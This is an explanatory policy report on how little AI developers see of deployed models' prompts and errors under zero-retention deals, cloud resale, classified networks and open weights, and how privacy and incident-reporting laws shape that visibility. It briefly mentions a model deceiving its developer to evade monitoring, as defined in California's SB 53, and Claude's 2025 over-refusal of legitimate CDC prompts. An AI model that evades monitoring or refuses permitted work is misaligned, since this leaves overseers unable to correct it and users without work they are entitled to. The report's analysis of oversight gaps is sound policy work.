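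A firm that bought its drafting tool from another company has less control. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates lawyers in that state, notes in its guide to AI that the toolmaker, not the lawyer, chooses the retention setting. The firm would have to ask the toolmaker for the records. The toolmaker may have kept its own copy of the exchange even though it has ZDR with OpenAI, so a company unknown to both the client and the court could hold the best evidence.

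The outcome would be similar with Anthropic. A fabricated citation does not break the company's rules, so Anthropic would have no reason to keep it under ZDR. But if the brief defended someone accused of building a bomb and described the device in detail, a classifier might flag it, and Anthropic could then still have the whole exchange two years later, including the fabricated citation.

An Anthropic customer can switch on 30-day storage for one workspace (a separate area within its account) and keep ZDR for the rest. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* states that the setting applies only to requests sent afterwards. The firm could use it to keep a record of the next exchange that produces a fabricated citation, but not to recover the first one.

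### Who asks for ZDR

Demand for zero data retention (ZDR) comes largely from organisations that hold other people's confidential information. OpenAI mentions financial records, health data, confidential business plans and proprietary research when it describes the customers it consulted about ZDR. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many companies, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required data retention. Anthropic worked on an alternative with a group whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks.

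Lawyers also have professional reasons to ask for ZDR. The Illinois guide considers it generally more suitable for sensitive information, but warns that some providers keep abuse-monitoring logs by default even when the model itself runs under zero retention. OpenAI's current terms differ, because ZDR keeps content out of those logs, but the warning is still a good reason for a firm to read the contract rather than rely on the term "zero retention".

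Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published the share of its traffic that runs under ZDR. Customers need approval for ZDR, which suggests that only a minority have it, but that minority could account for much of the traffic, because one bank can send more requests than thousands of small businesses. When a company that sells software to law firms has ZDR, the requests those firms make through its software can also be missing from the developer's logs. Without a figure for traffic, ideally broken down by sector, outsiders cannot tell whether ZDR covers a small part of business use or most of it.

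## Deployments on other companies' clouds and on classified networks

Businesses can also use a model without dealing with its developer. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to other companies' models through their cloud services, and the cloud company may run the model, keep the logs and investigate abuse itself. The developer may then receive no content, even without a zero-retention agreement. On a classified government network, it may not receive metadata either.

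### Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Amazon sells models through its Bedrock service. It runs each developer's models in a separate account that developers cannot access, according to Amazon Web Services' *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. For many models, Amazon doesn't store prompts or answers either. This is true of Claude Opus 4.8, for example, whatever settings the customer picks.

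The most capable models are an exception. AWS's *Data retention* explains that customers who want Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 must switch on a setting that lets Amazon store their prompts and answers for up to 30 days and lets its staff read them. Bedrock rejects requests from customers who haven't done so. Anthropic made human review a condition of access, and its 30-day storage rule applies on every cloud, as PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reported. On Bedrock, however, Amazon stores and reviews the content and passes none of it to Anthropic. For most OpenAI models, Amazon keeps only traffic that a classifier flags, and automated systems analyse it, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

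Amazon had planned to share more with model developers. In June 2026, AWS documentation described a setting that let Amazon pass content to developers that required it. Securosis, a security research firm, objected that regulated companies used Bedrock because developers never saw their data. Amazon still accepts the old setting but now states that sharing content with developers is "not supported today", which leaves it free to allow sharing later.

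Google, like Amazon, runs Claude on its own infrastructure (Sondre, 2026, *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure*). But a customer who uses Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud must let Google share the stored prompts and answers with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Google Cloud logs all traffic to outside models that it classes as "Advanced AI" and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. These models include Claude Fable and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT Astra. Both Google and the developer may run automated tools on the logs. The rule does not cover ordinary use of Claude Opus and Sonnet.

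Anthropic can therefore look for an attacker's repeated attempts in Fable 5 traffic on Google's cloud but not on Amazon's. If the attacker splits the attempts between the two clouds, Anthropic and Amazon's reviewers each see only the attempts made on one of them.

Microsoft treats OpenAI and Anthropic differently in its service, Foundry. It hosts OpenAI's models itself and does not make customers' prompts or answers available to OpenAI. If automated checks find signs of abuse, Microsoft may store a sample for its own employees to read, and each reviewer needs a manager's approval to open it. Customers can apply for permission to switch off this storage and review only if they have a Microsoft account team or are in an eligible programme.

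In Microsoft Foundry, data sent to GPT stays with Microsoft, but data sent to Claude may not. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, Anthropic operates the model and is the data processor even when Claude runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Customers can also choose a version that runs on Anthropic's own infrastructure (Tech Wire Asia, 2026). InfoQ (2026) reported that automatic safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's safety staff under either option. It also quoted a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, had refused to use Claude through Foundry.

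| Model and cloud | Who runs it | Who can store content | Who reviews suspected abuse | What reaches the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon, up to 30 days | Amazon | No content |
| Most OpenAI models on Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon, flagged traffic only, up to 30 days | Amazon's automated systems | No content |
| Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud | Google | Google, up to 30 days | Google and Anthropic | Prompts and answers, for abuse monitoring |
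| OpenAI models on Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft, samples of suspected abuse | Microsoft | No content |
| Claude on Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic, unless zero retention applies | Anthropic | Content, because Anthropic processes it |

The cloud companies built these logs to catch abuse. Google states that the sole purpose of its Advanced AI logs is to monitor for abuse, so even the content that Anthropic gets from Google is not meant to help Anthropic find wrong answers.

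Suppose a hospital uses an OpenAI model through Foundry, and the model writes a summary that leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy. Microsoft's abuse checks would not catch the omission, and OpenAI never receives the exchange. The hospital can complain to Microsoft, but Microsoft did not train the model. Foundry has an optional feature that stores a customer's exchanges so the customer can build tests from them. If the hospital had turned this feature on, it would still have a record of the exchange, but someone would have to send it to OpenAI.

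### Classified networks

A classified network carries information that a government restricts to people with security clearance. Some of these networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet, and data enters or leaves only when someone deliberately transfers it. A model on such a network runs on machines inside it. The prompts may be secret, and so may metadata, such as the fact that a particular office sent 500 prompts on a particular night, which is a reason to keep both inside the network.

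Developers don't usually describe these arrangements in detail, but Anthropic had to do so under oath in a lawsuit. The company had refused to drop its contractual bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In early 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, partly arguing that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, replied in a court filing that the company had never been able to do this, according to AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026).

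Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but the government, which had just as strong an interest in proving it wrong, did not manage to. S&P Global reported that the government's lawyer did not dispute the point at a hearing in March. In August, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated Anthropic's lack of such access as undisputed and ruled for the company on most of its claims.

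Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. According to the order, once Anthropic has supplied the model to the department or one of its main contractors, it cannot view the department's prompts or access, alter or shut down the model. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the tool cannot block anything. OpenAI learns more from a customer with zero data retention, because its own classifiers check every request. Anthropic therefore relies on its contract to ban certain uses and has no technical means of enforcing those bans.

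The model also doesn't change while it is in use, so Anthropic has to train a replacement to correct a fault. Cloud providers and the department then test the replacement with prompts that resemble real tasks, and compare its answers with earlier results and with the answers people would give. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests; it only responds to feedback and requests. A fault that nobody reports could survive several replacements. But because the model is fixed, investigators can rerun an old prompt months later on exactly the model that first answered it, if they kept both.

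Only the department and its contractors can start such an investigation without asking anyone else for the records. Secrecy is only part of the obstacle for Anthropic. The department granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, so the department could presumably show a classified prompt to cleared Anthropic staff if it wanted to.

A developer may take a risk by asking about the government's use of its model. During a military operation, an Anthropic executive reportedly made a remark to a software supplier that the department took as questioning Claude's use. The court record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about the model's reliability, the law or something else. Under Secretary Emil Michael nevertheless cited the episode in his memo as one reason for calling Anthropic a supply chain risk. A developer that wants to keep its government contracts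 might therefore decide not to ask how its model is performing.

According to the order, Anthropic had received only positive feedback from its government customers about Claude's performance, apart from the dispute over usage restrictions. This is weak evidence that Claude rarely made mistakes, because Anthropic depends on those customers to report them.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US airstrike with two cruise missiles had killed 157 people there, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

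The US military used AI to choose targets in this campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) recounts that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. The military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Most of what the public knows about how the school became a target comes from unnamed sources. People involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and that it was among the sites Maven recommended for attack on the first day. They also said that some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that preparing a list of proposed targets took minutes instead of the hours it had taken in earlier conflicts. Bloomberg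 did not report that the software ordered the attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the site had once been part of a naval base, but that a wall had separated the school from the base for about ten years.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* supports this view, citing sources who blamed people working from old information. These accounts are compatible with Bloomberg's, because software that works as intended can recommend bombing a school if a database lists it as a military facility. Whether that is a software fault depends partly on whether Maven should have checked the age of its sources.

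Claude's part is even less clear. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reported that Maven uses Claude and other AI tools to generate targets, rank them and match them with weapons. But heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* cited analyses suggesting that a chatbot like Claude did not play a decisive role in selecting the target. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He also said he thought the company's principle that a human makes the final decision had been followed. The Next Web pointed out that he could not know this without knowing how the models were used. David Petraeus, a retired US general, also believes that a person made the decision, but that was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry.

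Amodei's ignorance is to be expected, since the court record indicates that Anthropic cannot see the prompts. Anthropic therefore cannot tell which of several things happened. Claude may have had nothing to do with the school, if another part of Maven took the site directly from the database. If Claude did handle the site, it may have received only the outdated label and repeated it, much as GPT-4 could write a fair summary of the two notes it received in San Diego. Or it may also have received signs that the building was a school and missed them.

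Claude clearly made a mistake only in that last case. The others call mostly for changes to the database and Maven's design, although Anthropic might still want to train Claude to warn people when a source is old. If Anthropic guesses wrong about the cause, it could spend months fixing a fault Claude doesn't have, or leave a real one unfixed.

### Open-weight models

A developer sees least when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then run the model on their own machines. Microsoft says Foundry customers can run a published model on virtual machines they manage themselves. On Bedrock, Amazon doesn't store flagged traffic for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, as it does for OpenAI's other models.

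The developer of an open-weight model may not know who its users are, and it cannot recall a faulty version that people have already downloaded. But errors in these models can be easier for outsiders to study, because anyone who has the prompt can run it again on the same weights and publish the result. Only the government and its contractors can do this with Claude Gov.

### Could the government or the cloud company do the learning?

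Anthropic's lack of access would matter less if the people who have the records learned from them. A government is in a better position to investigate a bad target than any AI company. It has the prompt and the answer, and it can find out what was at the site and question the officers involved. It also tests every new model before use, so it could add each failure to its tests and refuse a replacement model that repeats it.

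The Minab case gives some reason to doubt that this happens reliably. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded the change in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder. The information never reached commanders. After the strike, the military delayed an intelligence review, according to a CNN report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Bloomberg later reported that senior officials planned to hold back the findings until after the November elections. The Senate Armed Services Committee passed a bill that would limit Secretary of War Pete Hegseth's travel funds until he released the findings, according to Amnesty International USA.

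The department may have learned a great deal in private and may already have corrected its database. But more than three months after the strike, Amodei still didn't know whether his company's model had been involved, so the department had apparently not passed on whatever it had learned to the company that would have to train a better model.

Amazon's cloud business has plenty of material from Claude Fable 5, but it would need its customers' permission to read ordinary exchanges for wrong answers, and often their help in judging those answers. It could then warn customers about a weakness in Claude, but only Anthropic could train a new version.

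To learn from a failure, whoever runs the system would have to record:

- the model version, its settings, the full prompt and the answer
- the documents that the software added to the prompt, with their dates
- what other tools contributed, without which nobody could separate Claude's part from the rest of Maven
- what the person did with the recommendation, and how long they spent on it
- what later turned out to be true

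These records would need to cover successes as well as failures. An error rate of one in 10,000 recommendations requires a different response from one in 20, and an investigator who looks only at disasters can't tell what the rate was. Records of recommendations that an officer rejected for a good reason may be the most useful, because they reveal errors that hurt nobody.

The department could show complete records to Anthropic's cleared staff, but it has a good reason to refuse, because a collection of targeting prompts at a private company would attract foreign spies. It could instead report how many errors of each type it found with each model version. Anthropic could then see whether a new model was better than the last one, but it would have little idea why.

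An unclassified test case would probably be more useful. The department could invent a site, write an old record that lists it as a barracks and a newer note that mentions classrooms, and ask Anthropic to check whether Claude notices the conflict. This would reveal no real target. It would work only if the department had first identified the cause correctly. If investigators blamed only the database, the department might never write the test.

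Anthropic has fixed at least one problem after a government customer encountered it. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Users are very likely to notice a refusal, but a recommendation based on an outdated record can look just like a correct one, so the officer who receives it may not realize there is a problem to report.

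## What privacy law forbids and what safety law requires

Privacy law limits who may use a hospital's records and for what, even if the hospital wants to give them all to a developer. Newer safety laws in the European Union, California and New York require AI companies to report certain serious incidents, which they can do only if they find out about them.

### The hospital's purposes and the developer's

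The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most of its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. When a European hospital sends patients' notes to a model, the hospital is normally the controller, and the developer or cloud company that runs the model is its processor.

A processor may use the data only on the controller's documented instructions, and must delete or return it when the service ends. A developer that used the hospital's summaries to improve its next model without instructions would be choosing its own purpose for the data. It would then be a controller under the GDPR and would have to justify the use itself.

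Privacy law would make it difficult for an AI developer to build a product from patients' descriptions of their symptoms. Under the principle of purpose limitation, an organisation that collects data for one purpose may not reuse it for an incompatible one. Patients give these descriptions to get treatment, and few would expect a software company to use them this way. The developer would also need a legal basis, most likely a "legitimate interest", which it would have to weigh against the patients' interests.

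Health data is also one of the GDPR's "special categories", which an organisation may use only if an additional exemption applies. The hospital can rely on the exemption for medical care. A developer training a general-purpose model cannot easily do so, and asking every patient for explicit consent would be slow and leave out people too ill to answer. Another exemption, for ensuring high standards of quality and safety in health care, could cover finding errors, but only where EU or national law provides for that use.

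Sensitive records affect the rest of a log too. According to *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, an organisation must treat a whole dataset as special-category data if some of the data falls in that category and the organisation cannot process it separately. A few hundred diagnoses among a million harmless requests could therefore restrict what a developer may do with the whole log.

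The GDPR also requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need (data minimisation) and to keep it no longer than necessary (storage limitation), but it doesn't set a fixed period. A 30-day log for detecting abuse is easier to defend than a five-year archive kept in case it becomes useful. This is a problem for research into errors, because investigators often don't know which records they need until a fault is discovered.

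A hospital can still ask the developer to look for errors, for example by comparing summaries with the source notes or finding out why one summary was wrong. The developer remains a processor when it follows those instructions. That status is harder to justify when the developer wants to use the same work to fix the model for every customer. The hospital also benefits from a better model, so a contract could describe the fix as part of the service, but a regulator might not accept that description.

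Searching for misuse raises a similar problem. A developer that stores prompts to enforce its own rules is arguably pursuing its own purpose, although it can make a stronger case that the purpose is legitimate and that a short storage period is enough. With consumer chatbots, the developer is already the controller, so it doesn't need a hospital's permission, but it still needs a legal basis and has to deal with the health data that people type in.

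### A proposed change to the GDPR

The European Commission wants to simplify these rules through a package called the digital omnibus. The part amending the EU's AI Act is already law, but the part amending the GDPR isn't. Member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on the GDPR amendments on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the current definition of personal data and still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

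Their text would also presume that a company has a legitimate interest when it uses personal data in connection with AI. *AI* (2026), a statement by the Austrian privacy group noyb, calls this "digital expropriation" and argues that big technology companies could use decades of stored data with almost no limits.

A legitimate interest alone doesn't seem to be enough to allow AI training on hospital records. It supplies a legal basis, but health data would still need its own exemption, and a processor would still have to follow the hospital's instructions. The Commission's original proposal included a limited exemption for sensitive data that remains in AI training material after a company has tried to remove it, but this would help more with a stray diagnosis on a web page than with a collection of patient notes. The proposed change could matter much more for consumer chats, where the developer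 doesn't need anyone's instructions.

### Anonymising the records

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so a developer might hope to remove patients' names and keep the rest. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on when data counts as anonymous are still a draft, adopted on 7 July 2026 and open for comments until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy (2026). Under the draft, data that passes all three of its tests is safe to treat as anonymous.

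- **No record isolation:** the data contains no combination of details that is unique to one person. A summary about a 41-year-old beekeeper with a transplanted liver would probably fail without any name in it. The EDPB notes that longer records are more likely to be unique, which is bad news for anyone who wants to keep whole conversations.
- **No linkage:** nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere. Patient notes are a poor candidate, because the hospital has the originals and a local newspaper may have written about the beekeeper. Answers to an opinion survey that omit age, address and similar details are more likely to pass.
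- **No inference:** nobody can use the data to reach a specific and meaningful conclusion about an identifiable person. General knowledge doesn't count. In the EDPB's example, someone who reads that green is a popular colour may guess that Connor likes green, but the statement is still anonymous.

An organisation can check whether data allows inferences about a person by producing it twice, once with that person's record and once without. Suppose a developer concludes that its model often leaves blood thinners out of summaries. If it would reach the same conclusion with any one patient's record removed, the finding doesn't depend on that patient's data. But if the developer can infer that a patient drinks heavily only when his record is included, the data fails the test.

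If a dataset fails a test, the organisation must then assess how likely it is that someone could identify a person in it by means they could reasonably be expected to use. The organisation can still treat the dataset as non-personal if that likelihood is insignificant, even if it isn't zero. If the likelihood is insignificant for most patients but not for a few, the organisation must treat the whole dataset as personal unless it handles the parts separately.

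Whether data is personal can also depend on who has it. The same record may be personal for the hospital, which has the patient list, and anonymous for a company that can't identify anyone. This distinction doesn't help a developer acting as a processor, because the EDPB judges data in a processor's hands from the controller's perspective. A developer processing records for a hospital therefore holds personal data even if it couldn't name any patient.

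The result differs for a recipient that decides for itself what to do with the data. The EDPB gives the example of a hospital sending excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. The excerpts do not identify anyone by themselves, so regulators would judge whether they are personal data from the institute's perspective. A hospital might share data with a developer on the same terms. The data is still personal for the hospital, so the hospital would need a legal basis to share it and should tell patients who will receive it.

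A developer can't fix the problem just by promising not to identify patients. The EDPB treats a contractual ban as a supplement to technical protection, with less weight than a legal prohibition. Anonymising data is also a use of personal data, so it needs a legal basis and, for health data, an exemption. The EDPB presumes that the original basis and exemption still apply if anonymisation is part of the same activity and serves the same purpose. That presumption fits a hospital checking the quality of its care better than a developer improving its product.

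In practice, the developer can expect to receive statistics and general findings more easily than individual cases. A finding such as "The model left out a blood thinner in 14 of 2,000 summaries" would normally be anonymous, and the developer would learn from it what to test. But the developer wouldn't learn whether the drug appeared in an unusual format or only in a nurse's note, unless someone at the hospital had looked. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes how the company used the three tests in a privacy audit of aggregated usage data.

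### American health records and professional secrecy

In the United States, HIPAA normally requires a hospital to sign a contract, called a business associate agreement, with a supplier before sharing patient data with it. The agreement sets out what the supplier may do with the data. In general, the supplier may not use the data in ways that HIPAA would forbid the hospital, although the agreement may let the supplier use it for its own management and administration.

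The contract may also allow the supplier to combine data from several hospitals to analyse their operations, which include assessing and improving quality. A developer could then compare error rates across hospitals on their behalf, which would probably reveal more than a search at any one of them. Training a general commercial model on identifiable records is much harder to justify as analysis of the hospitals' operations.

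HIPAA doesn't apply to de-identified data. An organisation can de-identify data by removing 18 types of identifier, including names, phone numbers and most dates, if it knows of no way to identify people from what remains. It can also have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. A supplier may use either method only if its agreement with the hospital allows it.

The American rule is easier to satisfy than the EDPB's draft. A note with a rare combination of diagnoses might pass HIPAA's list and still fail the draft's test for record isolation. A developer may therefore find it easier to get real examples of errors from American hospitals, and could end up knowing less about errors in other languages and health systems.

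Developers also set their own conditions. Anthropic's *Covered Models* tells customers with a business associate agreement to check which configurations may use Anthropic's most capable models, because the 30-day storage rule also applies to these customers. Anthropic temporarily offers eligible customers an exemption for their internal applications. A hospital might accept 30 days of storage under HIPAA but reject it under its own security policy.

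Lawyers have a separate duty of confidentiality. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association advised that lawyers need a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into an AI tool that learns from what people type. It added that a standard clause in an engagement letter isn't enough. Doctors have comparable duties under state law and professional codes. The professional, not the developer, risks discipline for a breach.

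### Wiretap suits

The California Invasion of Privacy Act forbids anyone to read or learn the contents of a message in transit without the consent of everyone involved. A company doesn't break this rule by reading its own conversation with a customer. But if it brings in an AI supplier, a court has to decide whether the supplier is the company's tool, like a tape recorder, or a third party listening in.

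In *Ambriz v. Google*, Misael Ambriz alleged that when he called the phone company Verizon, Google's software first spoke to him as a virtual agent, then kept recording and analysing the call to help Verizon's human staff (Inside Class Actions, 2024). In June 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case but let him amend his complaint (*Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*).

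In February 2025 the court refused to dismiss the amended case. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) warned suppliers that being able to use the communications might be enough for a suit to go ahead, even if they never used them. The court took this "capability" test from an earlier case, *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (Goodwin, 2025). Other judges have preferred an "extension" test, which treats a supplier as part of its client if it uses the data only to serve that client.

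In August 2025 another judge in the same district, Susan Illston, also chose the capability test. Her case, *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, concerned an AI assistant that took pizza orders by phone, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). Both judges decided only that the plaintiffs had alleged enough to continue, not that a supplier had broken the law. Other district judges don't have to use the same test.

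These early rulings still matter because the law allows damages of $5,000 per violation and a call centre handles many calls. Under the capability test, a promise not to train on the calls may not protect a supplier that is able to train on them. A supplier that deletes the content immediately, or can't decrypt it, has a better defence. Unless everyone on the call has agreed, a developer that stores calls to study its model's mistakes gives plaintiffs an argument they would otherwise lack.

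A doctor who types a question about a patient's record isn't obviously intercepting anyone's message. The risk of interception is greater when an AI system answers a hospital's phone or listens to a consultation and writes the notes. A hospital could ask patients for consent, but it would have to explain both what the supplier plans to do with the recording and what the supplier can do with it.

### Logs and reports under the EU's AI Act

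The AI Act gives different duties to a system's provider and its deployer. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. If a hospital buys a summary tool, the toolmaker is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A European hospital that built its own tool, as Stanford did with ChatEHR, could be both. The developer of the underlying model has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

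The strictest rules are for high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, policing and many medical devices. These systems must be able to log events automatically, and the provider and deployer must each keep the logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". For most systems, the EU AI Act doesn't state that the logs must contain prompts and answers, so a developer with a zero-retention agreement doesn't break the logging rule merely by having no content to keep.

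The provider must also monitor the system after release by actively collecting and analysing data on its performance, including data that deployers supply. It must report serious incidents, which are incidents or malfunctions that lead directly or indirectly to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
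- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition covers output errors as well as misuse. A wrong dose that kills one patient is enough.

Most of this isn't yet in effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the part of the omnibus that amends the AI Act, postponed the logging rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. High-risk systems already on the market by those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

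The incident rule has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it is outside the chapter that the omnibus postponed. But the omnibus did postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so for now there seem to be no systems for the incident rule to cover. The Commission hadn't published its final guidance on incident reports by late July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. It has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

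Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds deadlines and methods. Its signatories, who include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta, agree to look for incidents in sources such as media reports and to tell users and other companies how to report them. The code also mentions privacy-preserving log analysis as a way to monitor a model after release.

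### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow on 1 January 2027. Both laws mainly concern catastrophes. SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, harm from a "catastrophic risk", and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

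A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in particular ways, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A model that gave thousands of people slightly wrong medical advice could do more harm than many of the incidents on California's list without causing an incident the developer had to report.

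| Law | What starts the duty to report | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider establishes a causal link to a serious incident "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link" | Immediately, and at most 15 days after the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer, becomes aware"; 10 days for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026, but high-risk classification starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
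| AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | The developer has "relevant information about serious incidents" | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days after learning that its model was involved | 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| SB 53 | "Discovering the critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
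| RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The table gives the RAISE Act's trigger as the governor's office described it when she signed the law in December 2025. The bill the legislature passed that June also started the 72-hour reporting period when a developer learned facts that established a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. This wording makes it harder for a company to delay a report by putting off deciding whether there was an incident.

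None of these laws would clearly have required a report about the school in Minab, even if Claude had contributed to the strike. The AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity of the federal government.

### Must a developer report what it cannot see?

SB 53's reporting rule probably doesn't require developers to store customers' content in order to look for incidents. Without that content, a developer may not learn of an incident unless someone tells it. Large developers must publish a framework that covers how they identify critical safety incidents, but they have wide discretion over the method. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, so a customer could report one that the developer doesn't know about.

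SB 53 contains no rule about failing to notice a catastrophe, but HIPAA shows that lawmakers could have chosen a stricter approach. If patient data leaks, HIPAA treats a supplier as having discovered the breach on the first day it would have known about it "by exercising reasonable diligence". A hospital's AI supplier may therefore be responsible for failing to notice a leak.

The EU's duty is harder to evade because it requires developers to "keep track of" incidents as well as "report" them. A developer that deliberately avoided hearing about incidents would struggle to argue that it had kept track of them. But the Act doesn't require developers to read customers' conversations. A developer that had zero-retention agreements with every hospital in Europe could still make a reasonable case that it complied if it gave the hospitals an easy way to report failures and investigated those reports.

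For high-risk systems, the Act relies on deployers to report serious incidents. A hospital that identifies one must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities. This makes sense because the hospital has the patient, but someone there must first suspect the AI system. If a patient bleeds during an operation, the surgeon may blame the surgery and never look at the AI system's summary.

Reporting duties give developers some incentive to store less data, since a company that stores less will have less to report. Critics of these duties can easily overstate that incentive, because customers ask for zero retention for their own reasons, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have worked hard to detect more misuse. The more realistic worry is that reporting duties don't push developers to look for output errors, which customers are already reluctant to help them find.

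The omnibus lets the AI Office order a company to keep data and documents that the Office needs to check the compliance of systems it supervises. An order could preserve records that the company would otherwise delete, but it couldn't recover a prompt that was already gone.

The new safety duties don't override privacy law either. The AI Act states that the EU's data-protection rules continue to apply, with a few exceptions. One exception allows companies to use special-category data to detect and correct bias, and the omnibus extended it to all AI systems and models from 27 July 2026. It applies only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, wouldn't work. The company must also delete the special-category data once it has corrected the bias, and may not pass it to anyone else.

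A developer that already lawfully held the records could use this exception to check whether its model leaves out blood thinners more often for women than for men. It couldn't use the exception to investigate an omission that affects everyone equally. The exception is also a poor basis for collecting records from several hospitals, because it bans passing the data to others.

### Who keeps what at the hospital

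Suppose a public hospital in Europe buys a summary tool that runs on a general-purpose model. A summary leaves out a patient's blood thinner, and the patient bleeds to death after an operation. Investigators need to know whether the toolmaker's software failed to send the model the note that mentioned the drug, or the model received the note and left out the drug.

The table assumes that the tool is a medical device that counts as high-risk, and that the AI Act's logging rules already apply to it. A tool that only tidies up notes might not count as a medical device.

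| Record | Who must keep it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's record, including the summary if a doctor files it there | The hospital, for as long as national law requires | Staff who need it for care, and authorised investigators |
| Exact prompt and the model's answer | Nobody, under any clear general rule | The hospital; the toolmaker and developer on the hospital's instructions |
| Automatic event logs | The hospital and toolmaker, for at least six months, if they control them | Their authorised staff, and regulators |
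| File on the incident | The toolmaker; also the developer, for at least five years if it signed the EU code and its model was involved | Their investigators, and regulators |

A record of the prompt would settle the question, but it has the weakest guarantee of being kept. A regulator might decide that a medical system's logs have to include the prompt, because logs under the Act are meant to help identify risks. But the Act explicitly requires some biometric systems to log certain input data and has no similar rule for medical systems. The developer might have a copy of the prompt for 30 days, or none under zero retention.

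Europe's medical-device rules, which already apply, would require the toolmaker to report the death within 10 days of learning of it, once it suspected a link to its product. Those rules would govern the report because the AI Act requires reports on medical devices only for breaches of fundamental rights. The developer's separate duty under the code would start when it learned that its model was involved. If the toolmaker blamed its own software and didn't mention the model, the developer might never find out.

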